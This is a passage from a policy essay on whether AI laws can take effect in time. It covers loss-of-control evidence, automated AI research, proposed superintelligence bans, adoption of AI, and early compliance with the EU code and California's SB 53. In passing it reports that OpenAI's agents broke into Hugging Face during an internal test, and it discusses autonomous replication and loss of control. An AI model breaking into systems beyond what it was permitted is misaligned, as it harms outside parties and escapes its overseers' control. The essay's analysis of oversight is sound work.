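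The research on that question is thin. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could lead to loss of control. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but has serious limitations, not that the risk is small. They rated the evidence on autonomous replication, the ability that Barnett's scenario most depends on, as speculative because the only two studies had conflicting results. The review covers models only up to mid-2025, and today's are much more capable. They also suspect that strong evidence about the most dangerous abilities may never be available, since responsible researchers cannot test them under realistic conditions. For now, the case for strict loss of control rests more on theoretical arguments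 than on observation.

### The automation of AI research

Barnett counts a model that can do enough AI research as catastrophically dangerous because of what it might build, even if it could do no direct harm. He does not treat automated research as a separate pathway. He also thinks such a model would undo one part of his regime.

Better algorithms steadily reduce the computation that a dangerous model needs, so a compute threshold alone cannot work for long. Barnett believes that to restrain AI for more than a few months, governments would have to restrict some research. At present they could do this by monitoring researchers, because relatively few can advance the most capable models. Officials could keep track of them and interview them regularly, and a state that recruited them for a secret programme might find it hard to hide their absence. An AI system that does the same work does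 not have to be recruited, and its owner can copy it and run it on existing chips without a large training run that an inspector could notice. Companies also have strong incentives to build such a system, and its dangers are less obvious than those of a model that could help make a weapon.

Automated research would therefore defeat restrictions that rely on supervising human researchers, and it would weaken any training ban with a fixed threshold. It could also make laws out of date if only a parliament can change their technical definitions. The Centre for Future Generations warns that AI-accelerated progress could make governance frameworks obsolete within months of implementation. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said in November that forthcoming models could automate AI research and that humanity might lose control of the result, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt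 AI Race Grow*. Rules on release would last longer, because a company would still have to meet them before selling what its automated researchers built.

This event is also the hardest of the three to assign a date to. Barnett's definition of a dangerous model is so broad that the models behind the speed-up METR found at Anthropic may already meet it. Yet the US government was still able to take the company's best models offline during that speed-up. If automation is an irreversible event, governments evidently keep some of their power for a while after it begins.

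### The conclusion that prohibition must come first

If control becomes so much harder once a dangerous model exists, the obvious response is to forbid anyone to build it. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, draws this conclusion. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), published by TIME in September, he urges governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, an article for the British broadcaster LBC, he argues that a slower path to superintelligence would do nothing about the threat of extinction. He wants a coalition of countries to ban superintelligence at home and use its control over advanced chips to stop anyone else from building it.

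Legislators have begun to take up the idea of banning superintelligent AI. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a bill on 8 September, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced one in the United States. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, instead supports a call to stop the research until scientists broadly agree that it can proceed safely and the public accepts it.

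Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and his co-authors share much of this fear but reach a milder conclusion. They want the United States and China to agree to a verified slowdown, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Several companies in several countries would continue towards superintelligence, but slowly and with far less secrecy. Kokotajlo and his co-authors disagree with Miotti about whether anyone could reach superintelligence safely, but both proposals would need a way to monitor training in place before the dangerous model existed.

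Barnett's analysis creates a problem for a ban that covers only superintelligence. A model that automates AI research could be far less capable than a superintelligence, and once a developer had one, it would be very hard to take away the developer's means of building more capable systems. To work as Miotti hopes, a ban would also have to cover some weaker systems. It would then affect more products and companies, and would probably be harder to pass.

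Other critics reject the premise. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to an earlier article by Miotti, disputes that AI is close to a sharp transition into runaway superintelligence, and warns that a ban could block tools for designing vaccines or responding to climate change. It favours having independent experts test and approve powerful systems. The lost benefits are a reason to doubt a ban, but only the dispute over a sharp transition bears on whether a later law could work. If AI's abilities rise gradually, regulators will get several chances to respond to systems that are worrying but still controllable.

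### Where the argument falls short of the sceptic's conclusion

Barnett argues for acting early because nobody can identify the points of no return in advance. Nobody knows, for example, how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a system could start a dangerous run of automated research. The sceptic cannot use the same uncertainty to dismiss a law, because dismissing it requires some confidence that the point of no return will come before the law is enforced.

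Barnett also rates ten of his fifteen pathways as reversible or difficult to reverse. Governments could search for hidden chips, for example, if they had enough political support. Even his worst rating does not always mean that a law has failed. Nobody can undo an improvement in algorithms, but a government can respond by lowering its compute threshold and monitoring smaller clusters. Each step costs more and is more intrusive than the last, and Barnett expects the approach to become infeasible eventually, for instance if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model. The ratings are his own judgements, supported by brief arguments rather than measurements, so other experts might reasonably rate some pathways differently.

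Barnett's argument also applies to fewer laws than the sceptic needs. He designed his regime for governments that want a very high level of assurance, and he notes that its monitoring may not directly apply where the law relies mainly on liability or on companies reporting the results of their safety work. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois depend largely on reporting, and neither they nor the EU's AI Act forbids companies to train models above a certain size. A duty to report serious incidents would still have a purpose after someone had built a dangerous model, and the reports would probably matter more. A ban on training is the law that an irreversible event would defeat most completely, and it is still only a proposal.

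The early measures that Barnett recommends would themselves need laws. He wants governments to track AI chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor how chips are used, and require developers to report on their models' capabilities. These measures would not halt AI development, but they would be harder to introduce later, because chips are easier to track before their owners have scattered them across many small sites.

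## The case that law matters most during deployment and diffusion

A ban on training dangerous models loses most of its purpose once someone has trained one, but rules on how hospitals, banks and employers may use a model have barely begun to matter at that point, because almost nobody is using it yet. Some scholars therefore argue, against the sceptics, that law matters most in the period after a very capable system arrives.

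### From invention to everyday use

The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they also call normal even though both transformed society. They expect AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades, and they reject the idea that AI is akin to a separate species that might escape human control.

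Their argument separates three stages that people often conflate: researchers invent a method, companies build applications with it, and people and organisations adopt the applications. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for the World Bank, Narayanan also distinguishes early adoption from the slower adaptation of institutions. For example, a language model is a method, and a code editor built on it is an application. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, while businesses may need years to reorganise around it, as factories did with electricity.

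Different factors limit the speed of each stage. A model that passes the bar exam may be of little use to a law firm, because lawyers' daily work differs from answering exam questions. Narayanan lists laws and safety requirements among the limits on the later stages.

In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, so governments have many chances to influence the outcome and need to worry less about the speed of development. They think this would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, because many of the limits on a system's power lie outside the system. For example, a model would not gain a medical licence by improving its own design.

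If law matters most during deployment and diffusion, the sceptic is wrong to treat the arrival of transformative AI as the deadline for enforcement. The EU's rules on AI in hiring start in December 2027. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives that autumn, the rules will be late by the sceptic's measure, but they may still take effect before most employers use anything it helped to build.

### How quickly firms are adopting AI

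The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. About 18% said yes in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, a rise of half a percentage point a month. At that pace, the share would reach about 30% when the EU's hiring rules start, and half of American firms would be using AI by early 2031. These projections are rough, because new technologies rarely spread at a constant rate and European firms may differ. The survey also counts a shop that drafts adverts with a chatbot the same as a bank that has automated its lending.

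*The state of AI in 2026*, an August survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Agents carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. The share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed flat at 37%. These figures come from managers' own accounts, and "scaling" can mean many things. Still, the results suggest that firms are installing agents faster than they are working out how to profit from them.

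Narayanan and Kapoor's own evidence is older but supports the same conclusion. Narayanan notes in his slides that 40% of US adults use generative AI, but that it accounts for only an estimated 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after "thinking" models became available in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Access to a capability is therefore a poor measure of how much people use it.

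None of these figures shows how much of the delay is due to law. Firms may be slow because their staff lack training or because the models make mistakes. The figures also describe tools that people have to reorganise their work around, whereas an AI system that could learn a job as a new employee does would need much less reorganisation. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 Asterisk article by Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors, discusses that possibility. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything that top humans do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or lost its usefulness if developers build and deploy strong AGI within a decade. The adoption figures are thus good evidence about the AI of 2026 but much weaker evidence about the systems that worry the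 sceptic.

### The laws that adopters already face

A company that adopts AI has legal duties even where there is no AI act. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that for years before ChatGPT, regulators applied existing rules on employment, credit, housing and public benefits to predictive software. Most such laws govern an activity or an injury, so they apply regardless of what the model can do. The table lists the main kinds of law in simplified form.

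| Area of law | Who must comply | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | Manufacturers and sellers | Compensation for injuries caused by a defective product |
| Professional licensing | Doctors, lawyers and other professionals | A licence before anyone practises |
| Medical approval | Companies that sell medical devices | Authorisation for a stated use |
| Financial regulation | Banks and other lenders | Authorisation to operate, and reasons for refusing credit |
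| Employment law | Employers | No unlawful discrimination in hiring or dismissal |
| Public procurement | Suppliers to government | Whatever testing and safety terms the contract sets |

Courts and regulators have enforced these laws for decades and they will be in force whenever transformative AI arrives, so the sceptic's complaint about timing does not apply to them. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic intervention does not apply to them either. According to a review of their essay published on Jotwell, a legal scholarship site, the argument does not extend to laws on the harms of present and near-future AI, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

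General law is weak on AI because legislators wrote it with human decisions and physical products in mind. For example, courts have not settled how far product liability covers software, and an applicant who suspects that a model discriminated against her may find it very hard to prove.

### A hospital that wants to diagnose without doctors

Suppose that in 2028 an American hospital wants to buy a system that diagnoses patients more accurately than its doctors and without their help. The developer would first need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because software that diagnoses disease by itself generally counts as a medical device. The FDA has already authorised many AI devices, and its public list of them grew from 950 in August 2024 to more than 1,250 in July 2025 (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). But it authorises each device for a stated use, such as measuring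 tumours on a scan, and this approach is poorly suited to a system that can diagnose almost anything. A generative model can also change daily (Stanford Medicine, 2025), so the version tested in a traditional clinical trial may no longer exist when the trial ends.

The hospital would still need its doctors after authorisation, because state laws reserve the practice of medicine for licensed people. A doctor would have to take responsibility for the diagnoses unless legislators changed the rule. An injured patient could sue the doctor and the hospital for malpractice, and perhaps the developer for a defective product. These rules would apply regardless of when the developer finished training the model, and the hospital's insurer would presumably want to know about them before the purchase. *Beyond the Algorithm*, an analysis by the American law firm ArentFox Schiff, says regulation already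 changes how hospitals choose and buy AI.

Radiology has already been through a milder version of this. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Official projections now show the profession growing for decades, and Narayanan does not think this is because radiologists outperform AI at some identifiable task. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Legal responsibility could be part of what makes it more, but this example does not show whether that responsibility, or something else radiologists do, explains the continued demand for them.

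The hospital can also avoid much of the law, because the FDA has no authority over many decision-support systems, which advise doctors instead of replacing them. The developer could sell the same model as an adviser and leave a doctor formally in charge. Something similar has happened with simpler software. About 170 hospitals and care providers had installed a tool from the company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found that it performed poorly. The tool had not needed FDA review, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. As these systems improve, doctors might approve their diagnoses with little scrutiny, and the hospital would have replaced its doctors' judgement without any regulator's review.

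The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that FDA approval can take years and cost companies millions of dollars, so many build products for exempt areas of health care. Cato therefore wants lighter regulation. Its complaint also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that law shapes adoption, although here the law pushes developers towards products that the FDA does not check. Patients can also avoid the hospital by asking a chatbot at home.

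The example therefore supports a limited version of the diffusion argument. Existing law would probably prevent the hospital from openly removing its doctors until some years after the technology made this possible, and legislators could use those years to close the decision-support gap. If they did nothing, the protection would gradually weaken.

### When the user is an attacker

Someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers needs no licence or approval, and slow adoption by law-abiding firms does not delay the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this in their reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who discusses their question of whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). They say he agrees that AI will affect jobs slowly but believes the risks of misuse justify extraordinary government intervention, including limits on what companies may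 release.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that their argument about misuse never relied on slow adoption. It depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can withstand attacks. They judge how extraordinary an intervention is by how far it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated a harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal legislative process. They consider voluntary testing of models before release fairly mild, and a licensing system that lets governments decide which models companies may publish far more extreme. They doubt that such a system would hold, because one technical breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could defeat it.

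They would rather spend the effort on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Governments could, for instance, improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would make a biological attack harder whether or not the attacker used AI. They could also pay for AI-assisted searches for security flaws to protect schools, hospitals and power grids.

Bernardi and colleagues (2024) set out a framework for such measures in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They distinguish adaptation from efforts to change which AI capabilities exist or spread. Adaptation reduces the harm expected from a capability that has already spread to a given extent, by avoiding a harmful use, defending against it or remedying its effects. Against a cyberattack on a power grid, for example, criminal penalties might deter the attacker, security duties on the grid's operator might block the attack,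 and backup generators would limit the damage. Bernardi and colleagues see adaptation as a complement to controls on AI itself, a different emphasis from that of Narayanan and Kapoor, who are much more doubtful about such controls.

Both approaches need time between the appearance of a dangerous capability and its spread to people who would misuse it. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this time an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She notes that a capability is usually very expensive when a developer first demonstrates it and becomes cheaper later. She proposes using the interval to prepare, which she considers more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the capability from spreading at all.

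The length of the buffer is partly measurable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap between the most advanced models and those the public can use at no more than a few months.

Very little new law can be made in four months. The EU had to wait a year, three times as long, before it could fine the makers of general-purpose models, and the AI Act itself took more than three years to pass. An order under an existing power is much faster. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used one against Anthropic's Fable 5 three days after the model's release. In four months, officials could also warn the operators of power grids, give defenders early access to a model and make sure the most important software gets its security updates, but they could hardly draft a statute,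 staff a new regulator and have hospitals replace their old computers.

The four-month figure describes overall ability, and the buffer for a particular danger could be longer or shorter. A government that learned of a model before its release would have extra time. But anyone can pay to use many closed models from the day of release, and then only the safeguards on those models delay misuse. A thief who stole the weights could end the buffer at once.

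This makes adaptation a poor argument for waiting. A law requiring DNA companies to screen orders could work throughout the buffer if it were already in force, but a government that began drafting it when the dangerous model appeared would almost certainly finish too late. Some harms are also harder to adapt to than others. An operator may patch a flaw in a power grid within weeks, while developing an effective vaccine against an engineered virus could easily take longer than the buffer lasts.

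Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that resilience is politically difficult. It requires legislators to provide money and many agencies to cooperate, and they do not think the US federal government is good at this. They had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support. Their position depends on ordinary lawmaking working much better than it has so far.

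### The developer as its own customer

The main objection to the diffusion view is that a developer using a model internally to build the next one does not need a hospital or a bank to adopt anything. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies this as the point of disagreement. In the *AI 2027* scenario, superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a laboratory, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to come from repeated exchange between research and real-world use.

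Most of the barriers that slow the hospital don't apply inside the company's own laboratory. Its researchers may understand the model better than any outside customer, and they can use it before it is a polished product. They need no medical licence or FDA authorisation, and little existing law covers this kind of internal deployment.

The people who expect this route to succeed often have close ties to the industry. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Automating AI Research* that the full automation of AI research is under way and would lead to a future that is nearly impossible to forecast, though he says he holds this view reluctantly. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation in February 2026, predicted that within a year or two AI would expand each leading American laboratory's effective workforce from a few thousand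 to hundreds of thousands.

METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had probably doubled, mainly because of AI that Anthropic's own staff used. This is better evidence because it came from outsiders with access to internal data. The doubling happened while most American firms reported no recent use of AI, so slow diffusion did not prevent it.

The need for real-world feedback could still limit how far AI progress speeds up. In *Common Ground*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI able to do nearly everything people do would require such feedback. This is more convincing for some abilities than for others. A laboratory can test a new training method on its own computers in days, but it cannot learn how to run a hospital that way. AI research is therefore one of the fields that depend least on outside adopters. Its main constraint at present seems to be judgement. *From Bounded Self-Refinement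 to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, cites Anthropic's view that current systems are far along in carrying out research but still weak at choosing which problems matter. Hospital licensing and employment law would not stop them from getting better at this.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit in their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of systems builds a better one. Their claim that risks arise at deployment already has an exception. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which had not adopted them, during an internal OpenAI test.

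The objection defeats the claim that law matters *most* during diffusion, at least for anyone who thinks a laboratory could build something catastrophic before it has customers. It does not weaken the case for the laws that protect patients, borrowers and job applicants from the organisations that use AI. Those laws would also cover a successor system, however it was built, once its developer sold it to a hospital.

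The two camps disagree less about the danger inside the laboratory than their forecasts suggest. In *Common Ground*, they agree that a rapid improvement in AI's capabilities would be dangerous, and potentially catastrophic, if it happened in secret. They want developers to disclose their safety measures and incidents, independent auditors to examine systems both during and at the end of training, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Laws governing adoption cannot provide that information, because a developer is the only adopter of its system until it offers the system to others.

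## The case that laws change behaviour before they are enforced

California and the EU already make developers disclose some of what happens inside their laboratories, and New York and Illinois will soon do the same. If companies prepare for such laws long before they can be fined, even a law that becomes enforceable after transformative AI arrives could have done some good before its arrival.

### Why a company would comply before it has to

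The simplest reason laws change behaviour before they are enforced is that preparation takes time. New York's law gives a developer 72 hours to report a serious incident once it has good reason to believe one has happened. A company that starts designing a reporting procedure only then will probably miss the deadline, so developers have to decide in advance who assesses the event and who files the report. The National Law Review advises them to rehearse with a simulated incident before January. Security work takes longer still, and the European Commission accepted in its *General FAQ* that companies might need time to implement the cybersecurity measures they had promised.

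Companies also have to think about future lawsuits, because a court may judge a decision years after they made it. If somebody sues over a model released in 2026, the court will ask whether the developer took reasonable care in 2026, and a standard that legislators had published by then is useful evidence of what that meant. Customers and insurers can have a similar effect. A bank that expects to need documentation for its AI in 2027 may demand it in a contract it signs this year, and an insurer may make it a condition of cover. The developer then has to meet the requirement even if the regulator cannot yet act. Such contracts are mostly private, so it is hard to know how common this is.

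Early compliance can also give a company influence over the rule. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sit on a taskforce chaired by the Commission's AI Office, which consults them on changes to the text. In the United States, companies had influence before the laws passed. Gallagher explains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that legislators built the California and New York laws around developers' existing safety frameworks, the documents in which a company sets out how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

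Finally, one procedure for every jurisdiction is cheaper than several. The three state laws share a template that has effectively become a national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But California allows 15 days to report most serious incidents, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. A company that builds a single procedure will design it for the 72-hour deadline, so it may report incidents to California sooner than California requires. The states have also reduced the risk that Congress will make companies' compliance work useless. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that a developer will be able to meet some state duties by following a federal standard, if the state accepts it as at least roughly equivalent.

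### The companies that signed Europe's code

The EU has provided the most direct test of these arguments. The Commission published its code of practice on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Fines were still more than a year away, so a company that cared only about immediate penalties had no reason to sign that summer.

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies had signed by 1 August, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. Meta refused, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists Chinese developers among the other notable developers that did not sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

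The prospect of enforcement gave companies a reason to sign the EU code of practice. The Commission said it would concentrate on whether signatories followed the code, and warned that other companies might receive more requests for information and for access to their models. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines. The Commission's enforcement powers therefore seem to have affected what companies did in 2025, before it could use them.

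But signing was a limited commitment. The Commission promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith if they did not implement everything at once, and it lets them withdraw at any time. Some smaller companies disappeared from the Commission's list of signatories. Accexible, for example, was listed in April 2026 but not on 1 August 2026, when the list had 21 full signatories plus xAI. The Commission does not explain why on its page. All the large companies that had signed in full were still listed just before enforcement began.

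Signing the EU code is also weak evidence of how a company behaves. In December 2025, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) judged that companies' safety practices fell below the code's standard, with too little independent oversight and too few measurable thresholds. The French company Mistral signed the code, yet it came last of nine companies in the next edition of the index (2026), which urged it to publish a full safety framework. Mistral may still have complied, because the code requires a developer to send its framework to the AI Office and to publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. The relevant chapter also covers only the most advanced models. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether a signatory has changed more than its paperwork.

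### California before and after its law applied

Anthropic published its compliance framework for California's SB 53 on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before the law took effect, and was the first major developer to do so, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). xAI may also have timed its releases to legal deadlines. It published new versions of its framework in August 2025, when the EU's duties began, in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and in June 2026, shortly before the Commission could impose fines. Those three dates could be a coincidence, but the Future of Life Institute observed that five leading developers published fuller frameworks as the European and American deadlines approached.

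A framework can gain commitments without becoming stricter. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tracked 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven developers' frameworks. Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments, strengthened 13 and weakened or removed 11. Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the significant changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document.

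Zhu also asked whether developers told their readers about such changes. SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu called a change silent unless the company's own account made clear that the commitment had changed and in which direction. In the three revisions completed before SB 53 applied, 92 of 153 changes (60%) were silent, compared with 160 of 239 (67%) in the five completed afterwards. The share of weakening changes fell from 78% to 72%.

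Zhu makes no causal claim from so few revisions. Language models also did much of the coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. Still, there is no sign in the figures that the law made companies more open. Zhu explains that the law requires a reason for the revision but no list of what changed, so a company can comply by giving a general statement and leave readers to compare the old and new texts.

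California's separate law on training data, AB 2013, got a more varied response. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all posted documentation by the time the law took effect or soon afterwards. Anthropic tried to cover every item in the statute, while OpenAI posted a short, very general description. xAI sued to block the law.

New York's registration deadline may show whether companies act early again, since the state's portal was open weeks beforehand. To use it, a developer needs an authorised representative and a disclosure statement about the company. Lawyers are also telling developers to collect evidence that they follow their own frameworks, because New York can fine developers that don't. None of this shows yet how many companies have made these preparations.

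### What websites did before the EU's data protection rules

Researchers have measured early compliance more thoroughly in data protection. The EU passed its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016 and gave companies until 25 May 2018 to comply. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling, Utz and colleagues, 2019) checked the 500 most popular websites in each of the EU's 28 member states, 6,579 sites in all, from December 2017 to October 2018.

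By the end of May 2018, 62.1% of the sites displayed a cookie consent notice, sixteen percentage points more than in January. Of the sites that already had a privacy policy, 72.6% updated it close to the deadline. After May, the improvement slowed noticeably.

The sites did not wait for the first fine, but many made their visible changes in the last few weeks of the two years they had to prepare. If AI developers behave the same way, a law enforceable from January 2028 may change little that outsiders can see before late 2027, and anticipatory compliance will help only if transformative AI arrives around then or later. Changes inside a company presumably start earlier than changes to its website, but Degeling and colleagues could not observe those, or tell from a cookie notice whether a company had begun to handle personal data more carefully.

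### What the law added to voluntary practice

Safety frameworks are older than the laws that require them. Companies began to publish them in September 2023, and sixteen promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). SB 53 describes the frameworks as something the major developers had "already voluntarily established", in a passage quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026). Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) presents much of the company's compliance framework as building on what it had done for years. SB 53 did not cause this earlier work. But the EU was already negotiating its AI Act when the first frameworks appeared, so some developers may have written theirs with regulation in mind.

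Voluntary promises had their own weaknesses. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on pledges that the Biden administration had obtained from 2023 onwards, using what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, since the pledges mostly did not require them to publish evidence.

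The frameworks were often vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, marked twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. A company could comply fully with SB 53 and still score badly, because the state laws demand far less than an aviation regulator would.

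The table compares earlier practice with the main additions in law.

| Practice | Before the laws | What the laws add |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Voluntary | Fines of up to $1 million per violation in California for breaking it |
| Risks from models in internal use | No major developer published assessments in July 2025 | Quarterly summaries to California officials |
| Serious incidents | Mostly the developer's choice to report | Deadlines for reports to the authorities |
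| Outside evaluation | Voluntary, largely on the developer's terms | Expected of the EU code's signatories, if they can find qualified assessors |

The duty on internal use in California's law is probably the best evidence that the law added something. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in July 2025 that no major developer published risk assessments for models it used only internally. The law now requires large developers to send officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from that use (METR, 2026). Laws on adoption do not cover internal use. However, the summaries go to the state, so the public cannot judge how good they are.

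Gallagher points out that a $1 million fine is a weak deterrent for companies worth hundreds of billions. SB 53 may work mainly by turning a broken promise into a potential breach of the law, which regulators, journalists and the company's own lawyers take more seriously. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with high cyber risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected that reading but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". Before SB 53 applied, the dispute would have been only about whether OpenAI had kept its word.

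### The pauses and the White House Accord

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their AI development, though no AI statute required them to. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, OpenAI paused training its latest models, the Associated Press reported, and Reuters reported that it had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

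These pauses went further than anything companies had done to prepare for SB 53, which suggests that an alarming incident can change a developer's conduct faster than a statute can. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that the companies would have reacted in much the same way without any AI law.

Legal pressure may have contributed to OpenAI's first pause, though. OpenAI's framework requires certain safeguards before it can continue developing a model with "critical" cyber capabilities. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune (2026) in July that the model behind the attack appeared to meet that description. Since January, large developers that ignore their own frameworks have risked a fine under California's SB 53. The pause therefore can't be treated as a pure case of voluntary restraint. This doesn't show that SB 53 caused it, since OpenAI's agents had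 just broken into another company, which was reason enough to pause.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The Accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, but on paper it gives outsiders a role in checking developers more than a year before the audits in Illinois begin. One reason for caution is that the White House also obtained pledges in 2023 without creating a way to check them.

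The difference between a law and a promise should be clearest when a company would lose out by keeping the promise. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic had argued in December 2025 that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly dropping their commitments as competition grew. Two months later, it dropped its pledge to stop development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

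SB 53 did not prevent this because the pledge was in Anthropic's older, voluntary policy, not in the compliance framework it wrote for the law. Gallagher calls the framework significantly thinner and says it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. Anthropic says the voluntary policy describes best practice, which may go beyond the law or differ from it. Gallagher worries that companies have a reason to promise less once breaking a promise can lead to a fine. But the law probably did not cause Anthropic to drop its pledge. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the voluntary policy, blamed the pressure of a rule that could have forced the company to slow down while its competitors carried on.

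### Rushing to beat the deadline

A law that people can see coming may also encourage the conduct it is meant to stop. Climate economists call this the green paradox. If the owners of a coal mine expect strict limits in ten years, they may dig up and sell more coal now, which raises emissions before the law applies.

The evidence that announcing a limit on pollution increases pollution before the limit takes effect is mixed. *Should We Be Worried About the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2014) examines the period after the United States announced limits on sulphur dioxide from power plants but before they took effect. Coal prices fell, as the theory predicts, and power plants may have burned somewhat more coal. But the plants did not switch to high-sulphur coal, which the limits would make hardest to sell, and the researchers concluded that market conditions and other regulations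 had prevented a green paradox.

The EU's AI Act contains an incentive of this kind. General-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while models released from that date on had to comply at once. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. If the two extra years had been worth much to the company, it would presumably have tried to launch a week earlier. Leading developers replace their models so often that a long exemption for an old one is of little use to them.

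The incentive is larger for the Act's high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, because employers may keep them for years. A system that is on the market before the duties for high-risk systems apply generally stays exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. The maker therefore has a reason to sell as many copies as it can before the deadline and then leave the design alone, even if a change would make the product safer.

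A future ban on training dangerous models would create the strongest incentive to rush, because a developer that finished its model before the ban took effect would keep the capability. Barnett's account of irreversible events implies that one such model could be enough to defeat the ban. Reporting laws carry much less of this risk, because a developer gains very little by training a dangerous model early to avoid reporting on it.

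### What companies learn from a postponement

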